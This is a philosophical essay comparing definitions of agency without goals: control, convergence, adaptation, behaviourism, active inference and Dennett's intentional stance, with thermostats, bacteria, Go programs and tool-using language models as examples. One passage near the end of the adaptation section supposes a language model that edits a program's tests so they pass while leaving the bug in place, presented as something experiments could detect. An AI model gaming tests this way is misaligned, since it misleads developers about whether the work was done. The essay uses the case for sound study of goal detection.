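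They speculate that something with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. The sprinkler has no plasticity because nothing it could observe affects it, and neither does the rock, which stays put whatever happens. A rain gauge has plasticity but no empowerment, because its reading depends on the weather but doesn't change it. A thermostat qualifies as an agent if the temperature outside the house varies unpredictably. The bacterium, the Go program and the language model with tools should all qualify.

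This definition is much better than defining an agent as just a map from histories to actions, but it has an odd result. In a completely predictable world, every system has zero plasticity, because the observations could not have turned out differently. The planner would not meet the definition in a grid where the door was always open. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how observations affect a system's memory or beliefs instead of its actions.

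Empowerment has a similar problem. A simple thermostat's next setting follows strictly from its past readings, so if we already know those readings, learning the setting adds no information about what comes next. If we measure the information that actually flows under its own policy, the thermostat has no empowerment, even though it is heating the room. To credit it with heating the room, we have to consider other policies it could have had, as Klyubin's original measure does. Abel and colleagues define both versions but don't say which one an agent needs.

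The most serious difficulty comes from their main theorem, which is that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In two-player poker, for example, the extent to which Alice's play can influence Bob is the same quantity as the extent to which Bob can be influenced by it. This is natural in poker, where both sides are agents, but it also means that whenever a thermostat has both properties, so does the room. The test can therefore identify two things that influence each other, but not which of them is the agent.

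Abel and colleagues also prove that a system can't maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. Each look at a light gives the mouse at most one bit of information. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so all of that information comes from the world, and the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the room at the other end, the lever always works, so the mouse determines the light completely and learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and learns something from it. If this is right, there is no single scale from less agency to more, because a system that gains control may become less open to new information.

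### Convergence on a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without first separating agent from environment. Such a system is a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. These starting points form its basin of attraction. If a disturbance moves the system to a different point in the basin, the system still reaches the target set.

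A ball in a bowl is a simple example. If we release it 8 cm from the bottom and friction halves the width of its swing each time, it swings out to 4 cm, then 2 cm, then 1 cm, and eventually stops at the bottom. If we push it while it is moving, it still ends up there, unless we push it over the rim. Flint points out that every basin has a rim somewhere. The loss of energy makes this an optimising system, because without friction the ball would swing forever. We don't have to suppose that the ball wants to be at the bottom, though a critic might say that a target is just a goal under another name.

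The definition needs to say how small the target set must be, because if the set can contain every configuration except one, almost anything is an optimising system. We could avoid a cut-off by reporting the ratio of the basin's size to the target's. A ball that could start in any of 1,000 places and always ends in the same one would score 1,000, or about 10 bits. But a Go program would score only about 2, because roughly half of all finished positions are wins for each side. The program is impressive because it wins while a strong opponent is trying to stop it. The ratio doesn't measure this, so we would also need to say how strong the disturbances are. *Defining optimization*, a page on a wiki by the research group Dovetail, treats a formal definition of optimisation as an open problem. It adds that even a good definition might not give researchers a practical way to find out whether a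 particular system meets it.

A thermostat, a heater and a room make up an optimising system. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room returns to about that temperature after a cold night or an open window. A thermostat that the factory wired backwards also belongs to an optimising system, but with different targets. If the room starts below 20 °C, the heater stays off and the room cools to the temperature outside. If it starts above 20 °C, the heater stays on and the room gets as hot as the heater can make it. Both final temperatures are stable, so we can't use the definition of an optimising system to say that the device is broken.

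Whether the rock returns to its place depends on the pipe. In a straight pipe, a rock that someone nudges loose will wash away. But if the pipe narrows downstream, the current will carry the rock back and wedge it in place again. The rock, the water and the narrowing pipe then converge on a blocked pipe, as the ball and bowl converge on a ball at the bottom. The bacterium converges more loosely because its tumbles are random, but if we move it a short distance away from food, it will usually drift back towards it. A language model with tools converges on some tasks. If someone deletes a file from a program it is repairing, a capable system will detect the error and write the file again. Experimenters could measure how large a disturbance such a system can recover from.

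The whole system converges, so we still have to identify which part of it is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part that someone could change to redirect the system to a new target. This works quite well for a heated room, where turning the thermostat's dial changes the final temperature. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) objects that changing almost any part of a system will change its outcome. Moving the bowl changes where the ball settles, but the bowl is not an agent.

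We also can't identify the agent by removing parts until the rest no longer converges, because more than one part can be necessary. The room won't stay at 20 °C without the thermostat, but it won't without the heater either. The ball, the bowl and gravity are likewise all necessary. I think Flint's definition is best understood as a definition of optimisation, which agents often take part in, rather than of agents.

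### Adaptation to consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent on this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock blocking the pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

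Testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects is a good answer to the objection that any behaviour maximises something. Shah's robot fails this test because it would keep twitching whatever effect its twitches had. The result depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, which an observer can't invent afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues explain the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

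P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse therefore does better by going right. If experimenters change q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two numbers are reversed and the mouse does better by going left. The same happens if they instead change p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. In general, the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so if the experimenters make both changes, the advantage is positive again and the mouse should go right. A mouse that changes direction in each of these cases is adapting to the consequences of its actions.

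The mouse needs a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that it plays many rounds, and they distinguish two kinds of intervention. The experimenters might move the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, but then the mouse can't respond, so this doesn't test whether it is an agent. To test that, they have to change the probabilities for every round, let the mouse learn, and then see how its behaviour has changed.

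A two-layer diagram turns this idea into a procedure. One layer contains the mouse's choice D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. The other contains the rule behind each variable: the mouse's policy for D, the slipperiness p for X and the cheese's location q for U. The experimenters change one rule at a time while holding the others fixed. If changing q changes the mouse's policy, they draw an arrow from q to the policy. They apply the same test to p.

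Two further tests show which arrows matter most. In the first, the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop responding to p, which shows that it cared about slipping only because slipping affected its chance of getting cheese. In the second, they cut off all the effects of the mouse's choice. If the mouse still responds to q, the cause must be something other than the consequences of its actions, such as a smell that makes it turn left. An arrow that passes both tests identifies D as a decision and U as the utility that the decision serves. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance what the mouse is after, although the procedure ends by naming something that looks much like a goal.

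Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right diagram, but their proof assumes that every agent maximises expected utility under every change the experimenters make, which no real mouse does. The proof therefore relies on goals, even though the definition doesn't mention them. The procedure also wrongly counts two agents as one if they share the same utility, as when a robot helping a person has that person's preferences as its utility. The result also depends on which variables the researcher included in the diagram.

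The method can still help find influence that designers did not expect. Recommender systems may push people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict and click more reliably. One proposed solution is to train the system on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing from changing them. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system's policy would change if people's opinions responded differently to recommendations. The policy would change if the developers built the user model from ordinary records of past clicks, because those records already reflect how recommendations changed people. The system is therefore still adapting to its influence on them.

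### Thermostats, training and frozen policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler without changing the thermostat. When the room falls below 20 °C, the thermostat turns on the cooler and makes the room even colder. It will keep doing this indefinitely, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

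Kenton and colleagues take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program to earn more reward. If developers train the program in a world where its actions have different effects, they get a different policy, or way of choosing actions. The training process adapts, so it is an agent. Once training is over and the policy is frozen, the policy generally won't adapt, so it is not an agent. They admit that considering how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

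The bacterium seems to be like the thermostat. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it can't digest, and a single cell doesn't learn to stop. A population might, if the cells that ignored the useless chemical left more descendants. On this definition, then, the agent would be the lineage together with natural selection, not the individual cell. This would surprise anyone who thinks a cell is a better candidate for agency than a population.

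A Go program is harder to classify, because it has a trained network and also searches ahead using the rules. Suppose we change the rules so that the player with less territory wins. If nobody updates the program, it will keep playing to win under the old rules. If a programmer edits the rules used in its search, it will choose different moves near the end of the game, where the search can reach finished positions. Earlier on, it will still rely on a network trained under the old rules, and will probably play badly until someone retrains the network.

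*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction based on how systems process information internally. It divides them into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory, but combines past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, that rule changes through the system's own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though the paper doesn't claim that all of them are. It puts an ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I but lists a "bang bang" thermostat, which is much the same device, in Class II. Neither class qualifies as an agent, but the overlap suggests that the boundaries are not yet precise.

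Adaptation is probably necessary but not sufficient for agency. We could add a few lines of code to a thermostat so that it reverses its rule if the room repeatedly gets colder when the device it controls is on. The thermostat would then cope if its heater were replaced with a cooler, and Kenton and colleagues' definition would make it an agent. Many people would hesitate to say that so small a change makes it one.

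### Models that adapt within a prompt

A language model's behaviour can change a great deal as text builds up in its prompt, even though its weights usually stay fixed during use and make it look like a frozen policy. Suppose a model is repairing a program and has two search tools, one for the current code and one for an out-of-date copy. An experimenter secretly swaps them. After a few results that don't match the files it has been editing, the model might switch to the other tool for the rest of the session. It would have adapted to a change in what its actions do, without any change to its weights.

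An experimenter could check this the same way as with the mouse. She could run many sessions with the tools swapped and many without, and compare the model's choices once it has had time to learn. Then she could make both tools return the same results. If the model still switched tools, it could not have been responding to their effects.

We have defined a policy as the rule by which outputs depend on all past inputs and outputs. By that definition, the model's policy has not changed, because the model applied the same rule to a longer history. But the mouse's policy never changes either, if we include everything that has ever happened to the mouse in its history and treat its way of learning as part of the rule. Kenton and colleagues can describe the mouse as adapting only because they treat the earlier rounds as learning and define its policy by what it does in a single round afterwards.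 We can treat the earlier part of a session with the model in the same way.

So a policy with frozen weights can still pass the test if it takes in enough of its own history, though it will fail if it ignores the past. Miehling and colleagues, whose definition of agency builds on Kenton's but also requires an objective, describe a language model as having "contextual" adaptation. This is more than a thermostat has, which is none, but less than that of a robotic gripper that updates its own parameters or a person who can change strategy altogether. In Kagan and colleagues' scheme, the model would be in Class II if only its weights count as its rule, and might be in Class III if the temporary patterns of activity inside it also count.

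Adaptation within a prompt disappears when the session ends, unless the surrounding software saves something and passes it back. It may also fail for changes very unlike anything in the model's training. These limits are differences of degree, and experiments can measure them for a particular model and task.

The table below applies the four ideas to the five systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the rock and the thermostat, while most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions. Each verdict covers only the running system, not its designers, training or evolutionary history. In the control column, a system needs both plasticity and empowerment, and what it could do counts as well as what it does.

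| System | Inputs and outputs | Control | Convergence | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | Yes, with a constant policy | No, because nothing it could observe changes what it does | Only as part of a narrowing pipe with flowing water | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, but so does the room | Yes, together with the heater and room | No, unless we include its designers |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Roughly, near a source of food | Probably not, unless we include natural selection |
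| Go program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the set of winning positions counts as small | Partly, if someone updates the rules it searches with |
| Language model with tools | Yes | Yes, if it receives the results of its actions | On some tasks | Often, within a session |

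## Do definitions without goals remove purpose or rename it?

A definition can leave out the word "goal" and still depend on one. Some definitions have a blank that an analyst must fill in, such as a set of target states. She fills it with whatever she thinks the system is for, and her choice then serves as the goal. Other definitions use a technical term that sounds neutral, but only someone who already knows the system's goal can tell when the term applies. Critics of goal-based definitions worry that the word "goal" brings human psychology into descriptions of machines. The opposite objection is that goal-free definitions still bring it in under another name.

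Psychologists argued about this for decades before AI researchers did, because behaviourists had tried to explain human and animal behaviour without mentioning thoughts or wishes.

### Behaviourism

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), the American psychologist Clark Hull noted that people had long attributed adaptive behaviour to a special agent called "mind", which he wanted to do without. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he advised psychologists to guard against anthropomorphism by occasionally thinking of the animal in front of them as a robot built from materials as unlike us as possible. A psychologist tempted to say that a rat turns left because it wants food should instead ask what would make a robot turn left.

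Hull also helped design such machines. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, describes one that Hull worked on with a chemist, H. D. Baernstein. One button lit a lamp, as food makes a dog salivate. A second button had no effect at first. But if someone held it down for a couple of seconds and then pressed the first button, the current warmed a tube of toluene and mercury until the mercury rose and closed a new circuit. After that, the second button lit the lamp too. The machine reproduced a simple case of conditioning, and we can explain its behavior without supposing that it expected anything.

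Hull then tried to derive purposeful-looking behaviour from the same principles. Suppose a hungry animal in a box can scratch, bite or push, and only pushing gets it food. Its hunger lasts throughout, so hunger becomes linked to all three responses. If the link to scratching is the strongest, the animal scratches first. Scratching brings no food, so that link weakens until biting takes over. Biting fails too, and the animal pushes. Pushing brings food, which strengthens its link with hunger. An onlooker would say that the animal tried different things until it got what it wanted. Hull thought he could explain this behaviour with stimuli, responses and the strengths of the links between them.

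The behaviourist B. F. Skinner replaced wanting with reinforcement. A rat presses a bar, a food pellet drops, and the rat then presses the bar more often. The pellet is a reinforcer because it has this effect, and Skinner didn't need to add that the rat wants it. On his view, the arrangement by which pellets follow bar presses selects the rat's successful actions, much as natural selection works without anyone choosing. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* emphasises that on this view the animal doesn't intelligently select those actions itself.

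Skinner extended this account to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky accepted that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in experiments where rats press bars, but argued that outside the laboratory Skinner used them as paraphrases of ordinary mental terms.

In one of Chomsky's examples, a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner held that subtle properties of the painting control her response. But she might have said "Tilted", or "Hideous", or asked whether her friend remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could only reply that in each case some other property of the painting was in control. A painting has at least as many properties as we have ways of describing it, so one will always fit. We can identify the stimulus only after we hear the response, so we can't use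 it to predict the response. The cases seem to differ in what she noticed or what interested her, and those are mental terms. Chomsky concluded that talk of stimulus control disguised "a complete retreat to mentalistic psychology".

This is very like Shah's utility function that rewards a robot for whatever it does. In both cases the analyst copies the behaviour and then offers the copy as an explanation.

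Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement. In Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, a musician plays what he finds reinforcing to hear, and readers centuries later can reinforce a writer. The reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, as long as he imagines it or hopes for it. Chomsky argued that "X is reinforced by Y" then just means that X wants Y, likes Y, or wishes that Y were the case. The new phrase also hides the differences between those three. Nobody could apply it to the musician without first knowing what he likes, so it renames purpose in the second of the two ways.

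The behaviourist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). He agreed that Skinner's account of speech was a hypothesis that still needed testing, but he denied that it was empty. He argued that the painting in Chomsky's example is only one influence on what the viewer says, and that others include her past training and what her companion has just asked. If the companion asked which school the painter belonged to, "Dutch" would become much more likely than "Tilted". On this view, Chomsky's list of possible remarks shows that speech has many causes, which researchers can find by varying them one at a time.

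I think this reply is good but limited. An experimenter could show the viewer a hundred paintings, varying the subject, the light and the brushwork, and ask about the school each time. If the viewer says "Dutch" whenever a painting shows a quiet room with a window on the left, even when the painter was French, the experimenter has identified the stimulus and can predict her answer to the next painting without asking what she wants. But Skinner's book interpreted everyday examples and reported no such experiments, and it is hard to see how anyone would run one for the remark about the camping trip. So the terms have content where someone has run the experiments, and Chomsky was right about most of the cases in the book.

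The same distinction applies to reinforcement. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens a response, then "reinforcers strengthen responses" is a tautology. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1950) suggested a way to avoid this in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Once we know that pellets make a rat press a bar more often, we can predict that they will also make it pull a chain more often, and that prediction could be false.

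Hull explains a hungry animal's behavior by a need that food reduces. We can measure hunger by the hours since the last meal, before we see what the animal does. Other needs are harder to identify independently of behavior. Chomsky describes an experiment by Hugh Blodgett in which rats explored a maze without any reward. When Blodgett introduced food, their errors dropped markedly, so they had already learned the layout. Psychologists who believed that all learning reduces some drive responded by proposing an exploratory drive. In other experiments, monkeys kept solving problems just to look out of a window for 30 seconds, which seemed to require a drive too. If the only evidence for a drive is the learning it is supposed to explain, "the rat has an exploratory drive" means no more than "the rat wanted to explore". A researcher could give such a claim more content by showing, for example,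 that monkeys work harder for the window after a longer time in a bare room.

### Active inference

Active inference is a more recent theory, mainly due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes perception and action in the language of statistics. It begins with a boundary between a system and its surroundings called a Markov blanket. If μ stands for the states inside, η for the states outside and b for the states of the blanket, then:

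P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) · P(η | b)

This means that once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives us no further information about the outside, and vice versa.

Suppose a bacterium is near food half the time. Its receptor is on with probability 0.9 when food is nearby and 0.1 when it isn't. A chemical signal inside the cell is high with probability 0.8 when the receptor is on and 0.2 when it is off. If we don't know the receptor's state, knowing whether there is food helps us predict the signal, which is high with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 when there is food and 0.26 when there isn't. But if we know the receptor is on, the probability is 0.8 whether or not there is food. The receptor therefore separates the food from the signal. In a full model, the blanket would also include active states, through which the inside affects the outside, such as the motors that turn the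 bacterium's tails.

Friston holds that a system with such a boundary can persist only if it keeps its surprise low. Surprise here is a number and not a feeling. If a model gives an observation o the probability P(o), the surprise is −log₂ P(o). Suppose a model of a healthy person gives a body temperature of 37 °C a probability of 1/2 and a temperature of 33 °C a probability of 1/1,024. The first has a surprise of 1 bit and the second has a surprise of 10 bits. Organisms usually can't calculate surprise directly, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense. In the theory they reduce a quantity called free energy instead:

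F = surprise + D

D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes are from the beliefs it should have according to Bayes's rule. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes the two ways a system can reduce surprise. It can change its model to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit its model, which is action. A cold person might revise his beliefs about the weather, but he can't safely revise the expectation that his body is at 37 °C, so he puts on a coat.

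This is where preferences come in. The coat is explained by a prior belief, a probability that the model assigns before any observation. We can describe a thermostat in the same way. Suppose its model gives a room at 20 °C a probability of 0.8 and a room at 15 °C a probability of 0.2. The surprise is 0.32 bits in the warm room and 2.32 bits in the cold one, so turning on the heater saves 2 bits. We could get the same result from a utility function that ranks the warm room 2 points above the cold one. In general, we can turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a prior:

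P(o) = 2^u(o) / (sum of 2^u over all outcomes)

The outcome with the highest utility is then the least surprising. Active inference also favors actions likely to reduce uncertainty, so it doesn't always lead to the same action as maximizing expected utility. But the prior contains all the information about outcomes that the utility function did.

Whether this is renaming depends on where the prior comes from. Critics of the theory have asked why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms. For a creature that expects to eat and move around, starving in the dark would be very surprising. This answer works only if the model includes an expectation of food. If the modeller added that expectation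 because she knows that animals want food, it serves the same function as a goal.

Defenders of the theory reply that the analyst isn't free to choose the prior. It describes the states in which an organism of that kind is usually found, because organisms that strayed too far from them died. A fish expects water in the sense that living fish are nearly always in water, which anyone can check. But a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day in his cell is usually found there, and he doesn't prefer it. A thermostat that the factory wired backwards usually has a cold room around it in winter, so on this approach it expects the cold and is working correctly. Defenders could average over the whole species, or over all thermostats of that design, but then they have to justify choosing that group. Analysts can measure the prior without relying on purpose, but it may not match what the system wants, and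 if they adjust it until it does, it becomes a utility function in different notation.

Other critics focus on the boundary. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) point out that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the term, used it for a feature of models that shows a statistician which variables she can ignore. They argue that the mathematics alone doesn't justify treating blankets as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings, as Friston and his followers do. In a row of falling dominoes, for example, if we know whether and when the third one fell, learning about the first adds no information about the fifth. The third domino is therefore a Markov blanket, even though there is no agent on either side of it.

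Some defenders of active inference answer that a blanket is a physical fact, because it reflects which things affect each other directly. Others accept that the theory is a way of modelling. Mel Andrews (2021), in *The Math Is Not the Territory*, argues that the free energy principle is a formal framework that makes no claim about the world until somebody applies it to a particular system. That seems to me a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it also means we can't use the mathematics alone to find out which things are agents.

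Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai (2021) raise a different objection in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They show that papers on the subject use definitions of Markov blankets that are not equivalent, and they give counterexamples to a central step in Friston's original argument that the inside of any system with a blanket appears to infer what is outside. They add that these problems don't rule out the general idea. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the criticisms concerned an early formulation, and they set out further conditions on how the inside, the blanket and the outside influence each other. If the result holds only under those conditions, having a blanket is not enough, and a researcher has to check the conditions for each system.

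Kapelko's own definition shows how easily a goal can return. He defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment, starting from the premise that the "fundamental goal" of any living system is to maintain its own existence. He then finds that his definition accounts for goals that AI researchers expect many agents to share, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. But he had already assumed self-preservation, so the definition could hardly fail to account for it. His formula also weights curiosity and empowerment separately, so an analyst who chose different weights would get a different ideal agent to compare other systems with. Kapelko himself says that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

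### Whether two analysts would agree

These cases suggest a test. Suppose two analysts independently apply a definition to a system without knowing what the system is for. They can observe it and experiment on it as much as they like. If they reach the same verdict, the definition didn't depend on the system's purpose. If they disagree, a measurement might settle the matter, or a convention such as how many steps to look ahead. But if they can agree only after someone tells them what the system is for, the definition still depends on purpose under another name.

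Passing this test doesn't make a definition a good one. Any two analysts would agree that a rock has inputs and outputs.

Definitions by control remove purpose fairly well. To calculate a robot's empowerment, an analyst has to choose its actions, what it can sense and how many steps to consider. Suppose a robot in the middle of a kitchen can reach five cells in one step. An analyst who distinguishes the cells gets 2.32 bits. Another who records only which room the robot is in gets zero, because all five cells are in the kitchen. They can settle the disagreement by examining the robot's sensor to find out which cells it can tell apart, without knowing whether anyone built the robot to clean the kitchen.

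This is harder to do for an organism. Biologists often call something a sensor because it is for sensing, which is the third sense of "functional" and brings purpose back. The analysts could instead count as a sensor every part of the cell's surface that the outside affects and that affects the inside. That rule is clumsy, but it doesn't mention what anything is for.

Analysts also have to agree on what the system includes. Biehl thinks that we need a consistent way to identify an entity over time before we can say which actions and perceptions belong to it, and that this seems necessary for detecting any goal-directed behaviour. A language model can control more with its tools than without them, so analysts should state in their verdict which system they studied.

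Definitions by convergence risk reintroducing purpose through the choice of target set. A ball in a bowl is an easy case, because both analysts can release it from many places and find that it always stops at the bottom. For the bacterium, they could set out many chemicals and record where the cells gather. They would find cells near sugar and near indigestible chemicals that also attract them, and both would include all of these in the target set. An analyst who had decided beforehand that the target was food would call gathering near the indigestible chemicals a mistake, but only because she had a view about what swimming is for.

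The Go program is a borderline case. In practice, everyone takes the target set from the rulebook, which states the program's goal. An analyst who had never heard of Go could still record thousands of games against different opponents and notice that the program's stones usually end up surrounding more than half of the board, though she would probably need some luck. The definition therefore passes the test in principle, but I suspect most people who apply it to complicated systems will start from the purpose. They should then check that purpose against the system's behaviour.

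The analysts might still disagree about whether half of all final positions is a small enough target set, but they can report the set's size instead of answering yes or no.

The definition by adaptation depends on the choice of variables. The mouse on the icy floor changes direction when experimenters move the cheese or make the floor more slippery. Kenton and colleagues say that their method can find the mouse's decision if the diagram includes either the utility or a variable between the decision and the utility, such as the mouse's position. An analyst who records the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese will conclude that the mouse is after the cheese. A second analyst doesn't know about the cheese, which is mostly on the right, and records only the choice and the position. When he changes how slippery the floor is, the mouse changes direction, so he concludes that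 it is after the square on the right. The two analysts agree that the mouse is an agent but disagree about its goal. A third analyst who recorded neither the position nor the cheese would not find an agent.

The first analyst's method did not depend on her already knowing that mice like cheese. She could have included the lighting, the temperature and the smell of the floor as well, and her experiments would have shown which of them mattered. A wrong guess would only waste time, as long as one of her guesses was right. Her method differs in this way from Skinner's explanation of "Dutch", where the property he named could not turn out to be the wrong one because he chose it to fit what the viewer had already said.

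The analysts could still go wrong when the mouse fails to adapt. Kenton and colleagues require that the mouse be able to respond to the change, and that the outcome matter enough to it to shape its behaviour. If the mouse keeps turning right after the cheese has moved, one analyst may say it isn't adapting, and the other that it hasn't noticed yet or isn't hungry. The second analyst then explains away the result with a guess about what the mouse wants, as drive theorists did with the exploratory drive. To prevent this, the analysts should agree beforehand on how many trials the mouse will have and how long it will have gone without food.

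I think a definition can be goal-free even if applying it leads us to a goal. A chemist can define an acid as a substance that gives up hydrogen ions, and then find that acids taste sour. The definition doesn't mention sourness, but it helps the chemist understand it. In the same way, if two analysts independently find that a mouse's choices depend on where the cheese is, they have found a goal without assuming one. Kenton and colleagues describe their definition as consistent with the view that agents optimise something, and don't claim to have abolished goals.

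The objection has more force against someone who avoids goals because she thinks there are none to find, at least in machines. She would have to say that the result is only a pattern of adaptation and that calling it a goal adds nothing. But for an engineer, a purpose found by experiment can be more useful than one taken from a system's designers. Suppose developers ask a language model to repair a program until all its tests pass. One analyst thinks the target is a working program, and another thinks it is a set of passing tests. They can find out by making the tests editable and running the system many times. If it often changes the tests and leaves the bug in place, they have learned something that asking the developers would not have shown them.

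## Are goals in the system or in our description of it?

Suppose experiments show that a language model aims to pass tests rather than to write a working program. This usefully describes its behaviour, but leaves open whether anything inside the model represents passing the tests. Some philosophers think a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal. Dennett thought a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has one, and that such a prediction can reflect something real.

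### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. If we know how much the metals in a thermostat's strip expand, we can work out the temperature at which the strip will bend far enough to open the switch.

From the design stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is for, assuming that it works. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heater in a cold room without knowing whether it contains a bimetallic strip or a chip. This is quicker but riskier, because the prediction will be wrong if the factory wired the thermostat backwards.

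From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For example, a strong Go player predicts a program's next move by assuming that the program knows the position and wants to win, and then looking for the best move. She doesn't read through the millions of numbers in its network, and the same method works on a program with a completely different design.

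These predictions can be useful without being exact. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves about three to think about.

### Real patterns

Goals could be a convenient way to make predictions and still exist outside the mind of the person predicting. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues for this by comparing beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, and a ring's is in the empty space in the middle. But an engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict whether the lorry will tip over. Dennett contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody can predict anything with it.

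He then uses a picture to explain when a pattern is real. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. We could send someone the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or just send the rule. If a printing fault has changed some of the dots, we can send the rule and a list of exceptions. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 422 bits if 10 per cent are. If half of them are wrong, the exceptions take 900 bits, so using the rule saves nothing.

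Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing it all, even if nobody has found that description. People with different eyesight or interests might notice different patterns, but whether the data can be compressed doesn't depend on who is looking.

He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. You could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself, though it would need about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. If she realised that it was playing chess, she could instead predict what it would do by working out White's best move. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but she would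 do far less work.

Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both get rich, because Jones does less work and can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that there may be no basis for calling only one correct. In the same way, one biologist might say that a bacterium seeks food, and another might describe how its rate of tumbling depends on its receptors. The second description is longer, but it predicts that the bacterium will swim towards a chemical it can't digest.

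I find this a convincing argument that goals can be more than a projection. But it doesn't establish which patterns involve goals, since the black bars are a real pattern that has no goals. To find that out, we would have to compare a description that mentions goals with one that doesn't.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which follows a rule that takes it directly from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which chooses the outputs that earn the most reward under some reward function, apart from occasional mistakes.

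Some cases are easy to judge informally. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, "if it's cold, turn on the heater" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is built like a device, because it goes straight from positions to moves without looking ahead. But listing its weights would take a very long time, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it.

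An observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent she might be watching. She therefore averages over all the devices she considers possible, giving each a weight, to get M_d, the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device. She does the same with agents to get M_g. If she starts out thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

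Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall or one of the four balloons. This gives 24 contexts and 4²⁴ possible deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion.

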